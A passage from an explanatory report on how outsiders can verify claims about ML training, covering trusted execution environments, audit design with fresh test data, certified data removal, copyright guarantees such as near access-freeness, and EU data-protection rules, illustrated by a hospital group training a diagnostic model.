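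Their language-model experiments also shuffled the records but calculated ε as if the records had been sampled independently. A TEE would correctly attest that this code ran, even though the real ε may be larger than the stated one.

### Google's keyboard

Google already trains models for real users in TEEs. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, proposed the design, which Google first used to find words missing from the dictionary of Gboard, its Android keyboard. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports that it found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the extension to training:

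1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the training program itself, the hashes of the software that may run it, and a limit on the total privacy loss.
2. Each phone checks that the policy is in the log, encrypts its user's data and ties them to that policy.
3. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, releases the decryption keys only to TEEs whose measurements match the policy.
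4. The program trains with clipping and noise, and only its noisy results leave the TEE unencrypted.

The log prevents Google from showing one policy to auditors and another to some of the phones. The key service also records which results have already left the TEE, so if a run crashes, the program cannot release an earlier round again with fresh noise. A second release would reveal more about the data.

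The new system also improved privacy. All the uploads were available before training began, so the program could spread each phone's contributions evenly over the run, and this reduces the noise needed for a given guarantee. An English model had a privacy loss of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the previous one. These figures use a different measure, ρ, which a standard formula converts to ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

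With δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives an ε of about 3.4 for the new model and 6.1 for the old one. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months, and in a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed just as well with it.

So far, Google has trained only models with up to 10 million parameters this way, less than a hundredth the size of Open-1B. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need protected GPUs. Tandon (2026) reports that Google's data analysis in TEEs also runs only on CPUs.

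The hospital group could use this design to give encrypted records to an outside company for training. The design would not protect patients from the group itself, because the group already holds their records.

### Who has checked Google's system

Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, invite outsiders to inspect the published code and confirm that it is the code that runs. The most detailed published criticism comes from inside Google. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found that an insider could get around the differential privacy guarantee and learn about the data from what remains visible outside the TEE, such as the size of encrypted messages. They fixed the leak through message sizes, proposed a fix for one through memory use, and listed four other leaks as open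 research problems.

No independent audit of the federated system seems to be public. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review a related system, Private AI Compute, which answers users' requests on Google's servers. Ten consultants worked on the review for a total of 100 person-days, but it excluded the platform based on AMD's TEEs (NCC Group, 2025).

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a similar system at Meta, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed its privacy guarantees. Attestation alone would not have revealed a flaw in the approved software, because the measurements would still have matched.

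### Whom the verifier must trust

A regulator who accepts an attestation from the hospital group relies on several parties:

- The chip maker. It vouches for the signing keys, so it could also vouch for a false one. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, assume that the chip maker and the operator of the system are independent and do not collude. A developer that designs its own chips cannot offer this separation. Private AI Compute runs on Google's own chips, and for its first release Google points to the outside auditor's review while promising more independent verification later.

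- The authors of the firmware. A chip with outdated firmware can still produce a valid signature, so Google's access policies also set minimum firmware versions.

- Whoever has physical access to the server. In 2025, academic researchers with such access extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines, and anyone who holds such a key can sign a valid report for a program that never ran. AMD and Intel say that their TEEs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. When NCC Group reviewed another of Google's TEE products, it likewise left attacks with physical access to the processor out of scope.

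- The reviewers of the code. Few regulators, and hardly any patients, can check thousands of lines of training software themselves.

Physical access is a particular problem for the hospital group's claim, because the group trains on its own servers and so controls the hardware that produces the reports about its training. The regulator could require the group to train in an independent cloud company's data centre. To forge a report, the group would then need that company's help or a weakness it could exploit remotely.

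### Compared with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions, for example that nobody can find two files with the same hash, so it remains convincing even if the prover controls every machine that produced it. An attestation depends on a signing key staying secret inside a chip that the prover may own. Anyone who steals a single key can sign false reports about any number of training runs. The manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

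In both cases, somebody still has to check that the stated procedure is private and that the data are genuine.

TEEs avoid the need for proofs that take hundreds or thousands of times as long as training, and they can run ordinary training code without translating it into equations over whole numbers. Anyone can check a published attestation, whereas *Confidential-DPproof* convinces only the verifier who took part in the computation. A patient could therefore check the hospital group's report herself, or ask an organisation she trusts to do it.

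Cryptography and trusted hardware can also work together. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new weaknesses in TEEs. In their system for collecting statistics from phones, cryptography ensures that the server can decrypt only the noisy total, so a broken TEE would not expose anyone's individual data. The TEE still provides the evidence that the published code ran, so that evidence is only as reliable as the hardware. The method only adds up numbers, but sums can be enough for training. According to Daly and colleagues, Google's earlier training system used similar cryptography to add up gradients computed on phones, although computing them there limited the size of the models.

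## What can remain false when a proof is valid?

If the hospital group's proof is sound and passes every check, the regulator knows that one precise statement is true, for example that the committed model found 9,100 of the 10,000 tumours in a certain file. But the regulator wants to know whether the model will find tumours in future patients, who are not in the file.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or private training. They found that six were at least partly vulnerable to a provider choosing its training data to suit the audit. The cryptographic proofs were correct, but the statements they proved fell short of what an auditor needs.

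### From a file of scans to a population of patients

In Luck and colleagues' notation, f(h, S) = 1 means that model h passes the test on a particular dataset S, and F(h) = 1 means that h has the desired property on the whole distribution D from which new cases come. For the hospital group, S is the file of scans and D is the stream of patients the model will be used on. A sound proof makes it almost impossible for a model that fails the test on S to be accepted as passing, but it does not limit how a model that passes on S behaves with other patients.

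S can still be good evidence about D, as a poll of a thousand voters is about an election. But if the provider saw S before it settled on a model, a high score may show only that the model suits those cases. Several of the schemes either don't specify when the provider first sees the test data or suggest using a public dataset, which anyone can study in advance.

Luck and colleagues therefore define a secure certificate in terms of D. Let t be the highest error the auditor will accept and δ a small margin (unrelated to the δ in differential privacy). A model passes if its error on the sample is at most t + δ. Completeness means that a model with a true error of at most t almost always passes. Soundness means that if a provider passes, its model almost certainly has a true error of at most t + 2δ. They call this soundness "relaxed" because it allows a true error slightly above t, which is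 unavoidable when the auditor sees only a sample.

### Commit, sample, prove

To meet this definition, the two sides have to act in a fixed order:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n fresh cases at random from D and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on these cases.

The provider cannot change the model after seeing the cases, because the commitment is binding. The sample is therefore independent of both the model and its training data, and ordinary statistics apply. The chance that the error on the sample differs from the true error by more than δ is at most

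2e^(−2nδ²)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, so the chance is at most 0.00067.

Suppose the regulator requires the model to find at least 90 percent of tumours, so that t = 0.10. The regulator draws 10,000 scans that show tumours and passes the model if it misses at most 1,200 of them. A model has a probability below 0.001 of passing if its true miss rate is above 14 percent, and of failing if that rate is 10 percent or lower. The guarantee doesn't cover models with true miss rates between 10 and 14 percent, which may pass or fail.

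Halving the margin to 0.01 at the same confidence takes 40,000 scans, four times as many. With only 100 scans, the margin would be 0.20, so a pass would rule out only models that miss more than half of all tumours. The proof also takes longer with more cases, because it has to cover the model's answer to each one. At the speeds reported for *zkLLMPoT*, which follows the same order, 10,000 texts would take about five to seven days.

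The guarantee covers only the average error. If a rare cancer makes up 1 percent of tumours, a model that misses every case of it adds only one percentage point to its average error and could still pass. The regulator would need a separate sample for each group of patients it wants to protect.

### Why the test data must be fresh

The provider normally sees the test cases during the audit, since it has to run its model on them. It may then use them to improve its next model, or release whichever version does best on them. The figure of 0.00067 applies only to a model fixed before the auditor drew the sample, so a second audit with the same scans would have no such guarantee. Luck and colleagues consider it unlikely that any secure scheme can use public test data, or reuse data that the provider has already largely learned. They also found that standard statistical comparisons between the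 training and test data are not a reliable substitute for fresh data.

Even with fresh data each time, the auditor has to limit the number of attempts. If a provider submitted 100 unacceptable models, each tested on a new sample, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 6.5 percent.

The regulator therefore needs a trusted and continuing supply of scans that the hospital group has never seen, with reliable diagnoses. If the scans come from other hospitals, the guarantee applies to those hospitals' patients, who may be older or have been scanned on different machines. If they come from the group, the group controls the evidence. One compromise would be to use scans of patients who arrive after the group has committed to its model, and have an outsider select the cases and confirm the diagnoses.

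Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives to collecting new test data for every audit. The two sides could use secure multiparty computation, which computes a joint result without revealing the inputs, to keep the scans hidden from the provider. Or the auditor could keep checking the model on real queries after its release. OATH, one of the fairness schemes in their review, does this with the help of the model's users. But a harmful model may already be in use when the evidence arrives.

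An earlier scheme by Kang and colleagues puts the steps in almost the right order and adds a financial incentive. The provider commits to its model and the customer to its test set, and both pay a deposit. The customer then reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. But the formal guarantee covers only that test set, with no analysis of what the result implies about other data.

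### Why this does not rescue proofs of private training

The hospital group's main claim, ε = 2, is about how it trained the model. Training has to use the group's own patient records, so the group chooses the records and the regulator cannot supply fresh data. Luck and colleagues conclude that their remedy does not carry over to Confidential-DPproof, the zero-knowledge proof for DP-SGD. Privacy audits of the finished model cannot solve this problem, partly because they also rely on assumptions about the training data that the auditor cannot easily check.

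A proof that DP-SGD ran correctly on 100,000 committed records does not show that they belong to 100,000 different people. A patient treated at two of the group's hospitals may have a file at each, under different patient numbers. When the group merged two record systems, it may have kept both copies of her scans. If ten of the records are hers, her own guarantee weakens to ε = 20, even though the proof of ε = 2 per record is valid.

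Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, distinguish three things a verifier might check: the authenticity of the data, the calculation and the random noise. In their example, a hospital keeps patients' data on several departments' servers, and an outside analyst who wants to rely on its statistics needs to know that the records are valid and that the servers computed correctly. In their comparison of published systems, Sun and He credit Confidential-DPproof with making all three verifiable. For the data, this is true only in the sense that a verifier can check that the training used the committed records, since the proof contains no evidence of where the records came from.

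The example also shows that when several servers each contribute some of the noise, the total may not follow the required distribution even if each contribution does, because the servers' random numbers can be correlated. Proving each server's distribution separately would not rule this out, so the verifier also needs evidence that the servers did not coordinate their random numbers. Sun and He designed their protocol for statistics with such collusion in mind.

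### Signed records

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign her record with her own key. The provider would then prove in zero knowledge that every training record has a valid signature from a different person. The regulator would not see any names or records, but it would know that nobody had signed more than one record. Luck and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently and how to prove that it also protects against other kinds of invented data.

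*Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) describes a working system for a simpler task, collecting statistics from smart meters and phones with local differential privacy. A trusted component, such as the meter or a phone's operating system, signs the raw reading. A separate, untrusted app then adds the noise. The app must prove, without revealing the reading, that it started from the signed reading and used proper randomness.

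This takes each device less than 2 seconds and the server 5 to 7 milliseconds per device, so it could check 100,000 reports in about 8 to 12 minutes. But each proof covers a single reading and a simple way of adding noise. Training would require proofs about gradients over thousands of steps, and signature checks would add to that work. Bontekoe and colleagues consider the proof used in Confidential-DPproof too large for their setting.

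A hospital scanner could sign images in the same way. Its signature would show which machine produced an image, but not which patient was scanned, and a doctor would have to sign the diagnosis separately. If the group crops or resizes the image before training, the original signature no longer matches, so the proof has to include these changes. Older records have no signatures, and if the group signed them now, the regulator would again rely on the group's word.

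If patients provide signatures, a trusted registry has to give each person only one key, because anyone who can obtain ten keys can appear as ten people. The proof also has to detect two records from the same patient without revealing who she is. Bontekoe and colleagues faced a similar conflict when they wanted to authenticate each reading without letting the server link it to a device. Their solution takes the device about 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.6 and 1.1 seconds for their two schemes without this protection.

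It would be simpler for an authority to vouch for a whole dataset. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses signed information about an approved dataset to tie a language model's answers to that dataset. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about the life expectancy of a hospital's breast cancer patients and wants an answer that comes from the hospital's own clinical data. The method does not prove every training step. This lets it generate proofs in less than a second, according to the paper, but it also means the proofs cannot show that the hospital group clipped gradients and added noise. The signature also doesn't guarantee that the authority checked the data properly. If a health ministry approved the group's 100,000 records without looking for duplicates, the patient with ten records would be no better protected.

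### A certificate that states its assumption

Until signed records are common, certificate issuers can at least state clearly that their certificates depend on authentic data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* is a good example. It aims to certify generalisation, meaning that a model performs about as well on new data as on its training data. Nobody can measure this directly because the full distribution of future cases is unknown, so the paper uses an indirect sign.

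The method makes a few small updates to a copy of the finished model, each based on a small random batch of training data. Before each update, it estimates how steeply the error would rise if the weights moved slightly. This steepness tends to stay stable in models that generalise well, so large fluctuations suggest that a model may generalise poorly. Across 1,152 image models, the measure had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.58 for the best older measure. In five further comparisons, a sound and a faulty model had almost the same apparent accuracy, but the faulty model scored 3.5 to 16 times as high on the measure.

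The provider then proves in zero knowledge that the score for its committed model and dataset is below a public threshold. For VGG-11, an image classifier, the paper estimates that this would take 89 minutes, while proving the whole training run would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. Both estimates extrapolate from the published speed of Kaizen, the earlier system for proving training. The new proof is much faster because it covers only five updates with eight images each.

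The paper's proof establishes the score, but the link between the score and generalisation rests mainly on experiments, with support from theory that holds under certain assumptions. The verifier has to choose the threshold by testing models of known quality. The dataset must also be authentic, which the paper leaves to outside authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs. A regulator can therefore ask for further evidence on these points. For the same reason as with test data, it should also choose the random seed for the batches only after the provider has committed to the model and dataset.

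The commit-sample-prove audit needs fresh test data but works regardless of what the provider trained on. This sharpness certificate needs no test data, but it has little value if the provider chose its training data freely.

### Data use outside the certified run

Authentic records and a valid proof still cover only one run. If that run began with weights that the group had already trained on the same patients' records without noise, the finished model may contain details that the earlier model memorised. To rule this out, the regulator needs evidence about the starting weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* has the trainer commit to them in advance, and Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has the complete starting state. The regulator can then check that the weights match a published model trained on other data, or that they came from a random seed.

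An undeclared update in the middle of the run would have a similar effect. In Liu and Sharma's signed record, the state after each step must match the state before the next, so an update between two recorded steps would normally cause a mismatch. Only the random replays could reveal an undeclared change within a recorded step.

The group may also have used the records elsewhere, for example to train a second model, and the privacy losses add up even if both models have perfect certificates. A public register of releases, with a limit on the total privacy loss, would let the regulator total the losses the group declares. Controlling access to the data, as Google's keyboard system does, gives stronger evidence about undeclared uses. For the hospital group, this would require an independent custodian to hold the records from the start.

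### A different model in use

The group could pass every audit and then answer doctors' queries with a different model. Luck and colleagues describe the standard protection. The auditor signs the commitment to the certified model, and the provider sends a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. The proof shows that the committed model produced the answer from the scan the doctor submitted, without revealing the model's weights.

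Proving every answer may be too slow for a busy hospital. In OATH, the auditor receives commitments to the queries and answers and can check them later, so the group has to be consistent even though it doesn't prove each answer immediately. If the regulator trusts the hardware, a TEE could instead attest that the server loaded weights with the certified hash. If the group releases the weights, comparing their hash with the certified one is enough.

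### Changes made after certification

Developers also change certified models for good reasons, such as making them faster or adding new patients' records. The effect on privacy depends on whose data the change uses. The table omits the small δ of differential privacy and assumes one record per patient.

| Change to the model certified at ε = 2 | Guarantee for the original patients | Guarantee for new patients |
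|---|---|---|
| Compressing the weights | ε = 2 | No new patients |
| Training on new patients' records without noise | ε = 2 | None |
| Training on new patients' records with DP-SGD at ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
| More training on the original records with DP-SGD at ε = 1 | ε = 3 | No new patients |
| More training on the original records without noise | None | No new patients |

Certificates of accuracy are more fragile, because even compressing the model can make them out of date. In one experiment on directional sharpness, rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced one image model's accuracy from 92.0 to 91.4 percent and another's from 91.8 to 89.3 percent. The regulator would need to repeat the commit-sample-prove audit on the compressed version, with fresh scans.

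*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes suitable evidence for further training. The proof of each step includes a hash of the weights before and after it, and the trainer combines these proofs into one short proof. A manifest, tied to the committed dataset, lists the data sources, the hashes of the code that prepared the data and the rules for which records are eligible. The regulator could check that the update started from the certified weights, used only eligible records and ended with the weights now in use. The proof would also have to cover clipping and noise to keep a privacy guarantee for the new patients. The auditor would then sign a commitment to the new weights, because answers from the updated model can't be proved against the old commitment.

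## Can a guarantee show that data was deleted or a work was not copied?

Suppose a patient withdraws her consent after the hospital group has trained its model. The group can erase her file, but the model's weights may still hold traces of it, and retraining for every request would be expensive. A novelist whose book was in a language model's training data worries instead that the model will reproduce her text. Researchers have modeled a guarantee for each case on differential privacy. Both guarantees compare the actual model with one trained without the record or the book.

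### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, consider a removal procedure R that takes the trained model, the dataset D and the record x, and returns new weights. It performs (ε, δ)-certified removal if

Pr[R(T(D), D, x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D∖x) ∈ S] + δ

for every dataset, every record and every set S of possible weights, and also with the two probabilities swapped. D∖x is the dataset without the record. Retraining from scratch satisfies this with ε = 0.

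If the training was differentially private, a procedure that does nothing can also satisfy the definition of certified removal. The hospital group could leave its weights unchanged and truthfully claim certified removal with ε = 2 for any one patient with one record. If ten such patients withdrew, doing nothing would give ε = 20 for the ten together. Differential privacy is not necessary for certified removal. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and copies the label of the closest one, is not private at all, but deleting an example removes its influence completely.

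Even if the weights after a deletion are close to the retrained ones, they can still reveal that the deleted record was used in training. Guo and colleagues give the example of a model in which each training record affects a separate weight, which is exactly zero if the record is absent. If a removal method shrinks that weight to 0.0001, the nonzero value still shows that the record was there.

### A single step instead of retraining

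For linear models such as logistic regression, the error function has one lowest point, and deleting a record moves it. The method estimates the new lowest point in one step:

w_new = w_old + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the gradient of the deleted record's share of the error, and H describes how the error on the remaining records curves.

In a simple example, the model is a single number w, fitted to the records 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the sum of squared differences. The best w is their average, 4. To delete the 10, the method divides that record's gradient, 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, by the curvature for the other three records, 3 × 2 = 6, and adds the result to w. The new w is 4 − 2 = 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. With squared errors this step is always exact, so ε = 0.

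In logistic regression the curvature changes along the step, so the step slightly misses the minimum and leaves a small slope that could reveal the deleted record. To hide this slope, Guo and colleagues have the developer add noise before training by tilting the error function in a random direction. An outsider then cannot tell whether a remaining slope comes from the deleted record or from a slightly different tilt.

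The noise is enough for a limited number of deletions. If it has standard deviation σ, the leftover slopes may add up to at most

σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ))

before the developer has to retrain. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, this budget is about 2.3. For 100,000 records and a regularisation strength of 0.01 (a penalty on large weights), the worst-case slope per deletion is about 0.1, so the budget would cover 22 deletions. Bounds computed from the actual data are several orders of magnitude smaller and allow far more.

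Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features of a million photographs. Allowing for more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped ones were the hardest to remove because the model depended on them more. For the same reason, deleting the data of a patient with a rare disease would probably bring the model closer to needing retraining than deleting a typical patient's data.

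The definition covers only the new weights. It offers the patient nothing against someone who kept a copy of the old ones.

### How far this extends to deep networks

Like the method of Bell, Thudi and colleagues, this one does not support neural networks, whose error functions have many local minima. Guo and colleagues work around this by applying removal only to the last layer. If the rest of the network was trained on public data, nothing needs to be deleted from it. If it was trained on private data with differential privacy, the total ε is the sum of the ε for that training and the ε for removal from the last layer. On photographs of house numbers at ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 22.7 percent for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

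Later work pursues weaker or more specialised goals. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) builds on certified removal but aims to closely approximate a retrained model's predictive performance. A model can predict as well as a retrained one and still contain traces of the deleted record. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) is designed for developers who no longer have the original training data.

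The certificates of Wicker and colleagues work for neural networks, but each covers only a single answer. If records can only be removed from the dataset, not added, the limits on the weights are tighter and more answers can be certified. A group using such a model for diagnosis could keep giving certified diagnoses while it retrains.

A method called SISA also reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their answers. With ten equal parts, deleting one patient's record means retraining one network on 10,000 records instead of 100,000. The removal is exact and the method works for any kind of network, although retraining may still take too much computation for very large ones.

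### Different data, same weights

Whichever of these methods is available, the regulator still has to find out whether the group used it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the regulator cannot settle this by examining the new weights and asking whether training without the patient's record could have produced them.

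Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Two records with gradients 1 and 3 have the same average as two with gradients 0 and 4, so either pair produces the same update. If every batch that contained the patient's record could be replaced by one without it that has the same average gradient, a run that never used the record could have produced the same weights. Her record would then already count as deleted under a definition of deletion based on the weights alone, even though the group has changed nothing.

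A training log does not help, because it would still pass replay if the developer replaced the original batches with the substitutes. Proof-of-learning was designed to stop forgers who have only the finished weights, but here the possible forger is the developer, who has the whole log.

Thudi and colleagues prove that large batches make near-coincidences more likely, because averages over many records cluster around the same mean. Let σ² be the total variance of the update that a single record would produce, b the batch size and t the tolerance. Two random batches then give updates within t of each other with probability at least

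(1 − 4σ²/(bt²))²

as long as the expression in brackets is positive. With σ = 1 and t = 0.2, the formula promises nothing for batches of 100, but at least 81 percent for batches of 1,000 and 98 percent for batches of 10,000.

They conclude that an auditor can check only the procedure and not the weights, as with the group's ε = 2. Thudi and colleagues go further and say that their result invalidates all existing approximate methods. That is too strong for certified removal, which compares the probabilities of all possible weights and does not depend on whether another dataset could have produced these particular weights. They acknowledge that certified removal has rigorous guarantees, and ask for evidence that the developer actually ran the certified algorithm.

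Even if other patients' records would have produced the same weights, the model may still have learned a lot about this patient. An insurer's guess is limited by how probable the weights were without her record, and the existence of one alternative dataset doesn't establish that probability. Thudi and colleagues do see some merit in the argument that such a model can't have learned much about her, and they suggest that a run with large batches may leak less about individual records.

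### How much tolerance does a coincidence need?

In a small experiment with a network that reads handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches of 1,000 images whose updates differed from those of the original batches by about 10⁻⁶. The learning rate was 0.01, so the gradients differed by about 10⁻⁴. Whether a verifier would detect the substitution depends on how much rounding error it must tolerate, which they leave open.

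Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give the main reply. They study the set of data points whose gradients lie within a tolerance t of a given gradient, and prove under mild assumptions that its size shrinks like

t^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r counts the directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance makes the set about 10¹⁵ times smaller. A randomly drawn point would almost never fall into it, and Dixit and colleagues conclude that false claims of deletion can in principle be detected.

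This makes a coincidental match very unlikely, but a dishonest developer would choose substitutes deliberately. The digit experiment found close matches among real images, so the rarity of substitutes is not enough protection if the tolerance is loose.

*zkUnlearner* (2025), a zero-knowledge framework for verifying deletion, distinguishes exact substitutes, whose gradients are identical to those of the original data, from approximate ones. This distinction is more useful now than in 2021, when Thudi and colleagues assumed that rounding would always force the verifier to accept small differences. Open-1B's training steps can be replayed exactly, and a zero-knowledge proof over whole numbers also needs no tolerance for differences. Approximate substitutes would fail under such checks, but exact ones remain possible, most obviously when the dataset contains a second copy of the patient's scan.

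The verifier can also prevent the developer from choosing batches. If the developer had to commit to the dataset and choose the random seed jointly with the verifier, as in *Confidential-DPproof*, it could not pick convenient substitutes afterwards. Thudi and colleagues thought verifiable computation would need a restriction like this, along with evidence of where the data came from. The exclusion queries in *Training Witnesses* would also let the regulator check that no exact copy of the record was used in the new run.

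### Near access-freeness

For the novelist, the weights matter less than what comes out of the model. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, start from US law, under which she has to show that the defendant had access to her book and that the two texts are substantially similar. The law allows similarity that arises by chance. Their guarantee, near access-freeness, therefore compares the model p with a "safe" model that learned without access to her book C. The model is k-near access-free if

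p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

for every prompt x, every output y and every protected work C.

With k = 10, the actual model is at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. If the safe model has a one in 10³⁰ chance of producing a passage substantially similar to one in the novel, the actual model's chance is at most about one in 10²⁷. But if the safe model would produce a simple drawing by chance once in 2,000 attempts, the actual model could produce it about half the time. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for long and distinctive works.

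Differential privacy limits what a model's weights reveal, whereas near access-freeness limits only its outputs. A model could therefore satisfy near access-freeness while storing an entire novel in its weights, as long as it did not output the text. Vyas and colleagues consider this appropriate for copyright, because a few bits of a novel are too little to be protected, while leaking a few bits about a patient can be a serious breach of privacy.

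They also show how to build such a model without adding noise. The developer splits the data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. A passage that only one model has memorised almost disappears, because the other model would hardly ever produce it. The resulting k depends on how much the two models overlap:

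k ≤ −log₂(overlap)

If the two models share half of their probability for a prompt, k is at most 1. A k of 10 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.1 percent, so the models may agree on almost nothing.

### Can copyright be reduced to closeness?

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the comparison is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

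Near access-freeness is too strict because copyright law often permits a new work to depend heavily on an old one. Anyone may use ideas, facts and works whose protection has expired. Even protected expression can sometimes be used without permission. The US Supreme Court held, for example, that 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use. A model trained without the song would be very unlikely to write the parody, so near access-freeness suppresses it.

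Training the safe model for that song on the song itself would not solve the problem. The actual model must also stay close to the safe models for all other protected works, and if those were trained without the song, staying close to them rules out the parody. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that the safe models would all have to allow the same influences.

The guarantee is too lenient because a model can learn protected expression from other works that contain it. Andy Warhol made a series of portraits of Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright without being trained on the photograph, so leaving only the photograph out of a "safe" model's training data does not make that model safe. Vyas and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest removing related works together, but someone would have to find them all.

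Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, adds mathematical objections. The limit applies to one prompt at a time, so even k = 1 allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, over 100 prompts. Cohen proves that for any k, however small, some near access-free models let a user recover the whole training set through many prompts. Differential privacy does not have this weakness because it covers the weights, and therefore any number of prompts. The combined model's k also varies with the prompt, and Cohen proves that in the worst case the model can output a work word for word in response to a prompt that contains only the work's unprotected ideas. These examples are constructed, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

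Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, also reject the legal reasoning. They argue that a defendant who copied a work cannot excuse the copying by showing that the same text would otherwise have come from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and thinks the guarantee is useful only for making similar outputs less likely. Vyas and colleagues had left open whether courts would accept their approach.

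### Clean rooms and golden datasets

Cohen's repair borrows from the software industry, where engineers sometimes rebuild a product in a "clean room" from a description of what it does, without seeing the original. The guarantee protects users who would be unlikely to copy under such conditions. Suppose a user has at most a chance β of producing something substantially similar to a protected work when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every such user has at most a chance κ of copying with the actual model, across all their prompts combined.

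Differentially private training achieves this if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any protected work. The theorem gives

κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

where N is the number of protected works that the dataset draws on. With N = 10,000, ε = 2, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and a careful user whose β is one in a billion, κ is about 0.0075 percent. If β is one in a million, κ is 7.4 percent. Cohen guesses that conscientious users can achieve something in this range but has no measurements.

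The guarantee becomes weak for large datasets. With N = 200,000 and ε = 5, someone who accepts a 10 percent risk needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen's example gives 10⁻⁶, which does not follow from the formula.) The unit of privacy also has to be a whole work, so a per-sequence guarantee like VaultGemma's would not be enough for a novel.

Cohen thinks building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and building one large enough to pretrain a major model is hopeless. Nobody, including the user, can check β either. Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule, under which the provider compensates the user if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could settle this by examining the data, without reconstructing how the user wrote the prompts.

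Cohen calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man and accepts most of what Elkin-Koren and colleagues say about the law. They still disagree about how much it matters if a condition is too strict. A company that wants to promise its customers a low risk of infringement may accept losing some lawful parodies. If courts or regulators made the same condition a legal standard, it would rule out uses that copyright law deliberately allows. Elkin-Koren and colleagues would prefer to use such measurements as evidence, for example of how original a passage is compared with earlier works.

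### What an outsider could check

Near access-freeness is in one respect easier to verify than certified removal. It compares a model with safe models trained without the copyrighted work, so an outsider with access to all of them can calculate how much more likely the actual model was to produce a disputed output. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle establish the same ratio without revealing the weights. But as with certified removal, the outsider would still need evidence about the training data, in this case to confirm that the safe models were trained without the work.

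Evidence of certified removal has to cover the procedure. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* reports that its method also applies to approximate deletion. This is plausible for linear models, where the guarantee depends on a small remaining gradient and properly drawn noise, because the method already checks both. Such a proof cannot show that the group has erased every copy of the patient's file or of the old weights.

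| Guarantee | What an outsider could check | What it leaves to law or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the record | The new run used a committed dataset that omits the record | Whether other copies of the record or the old weights survive |
| Certified removal | The removal step and the noise followed the stated method, and the budget is not used up | The same, and which ε counts as deletion |
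| Near access-freeness | How much likelier an output is than from the safe models | Whether the safe models had indirect access, and whether the output infringes |
| Clean-room protection | Training was private, and how often a work appears in the data | Which works derive from which, how carefully the user behaved, and who pays |

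## What evidence about training do regulators accept or require?

A regulator in the EU or the United States could accept the hospital group's ε = 2 as evidence, but the main laws on privacy and AI neither require such a guarantee nor set a maximum acceptable ε. They mostly require developers to describe how they trained a model and allow penalties for false descriptions.

### When a model counts as anonymous

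The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about identifiable people. The national authorities that enforce it make up the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the GDPR does not apply to running a truly anonymous model, even if the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. The hospital group therefore has a lot to gain from showing that its model is anonymous, although the GDPR would still apply to the new scans that doctors submit.

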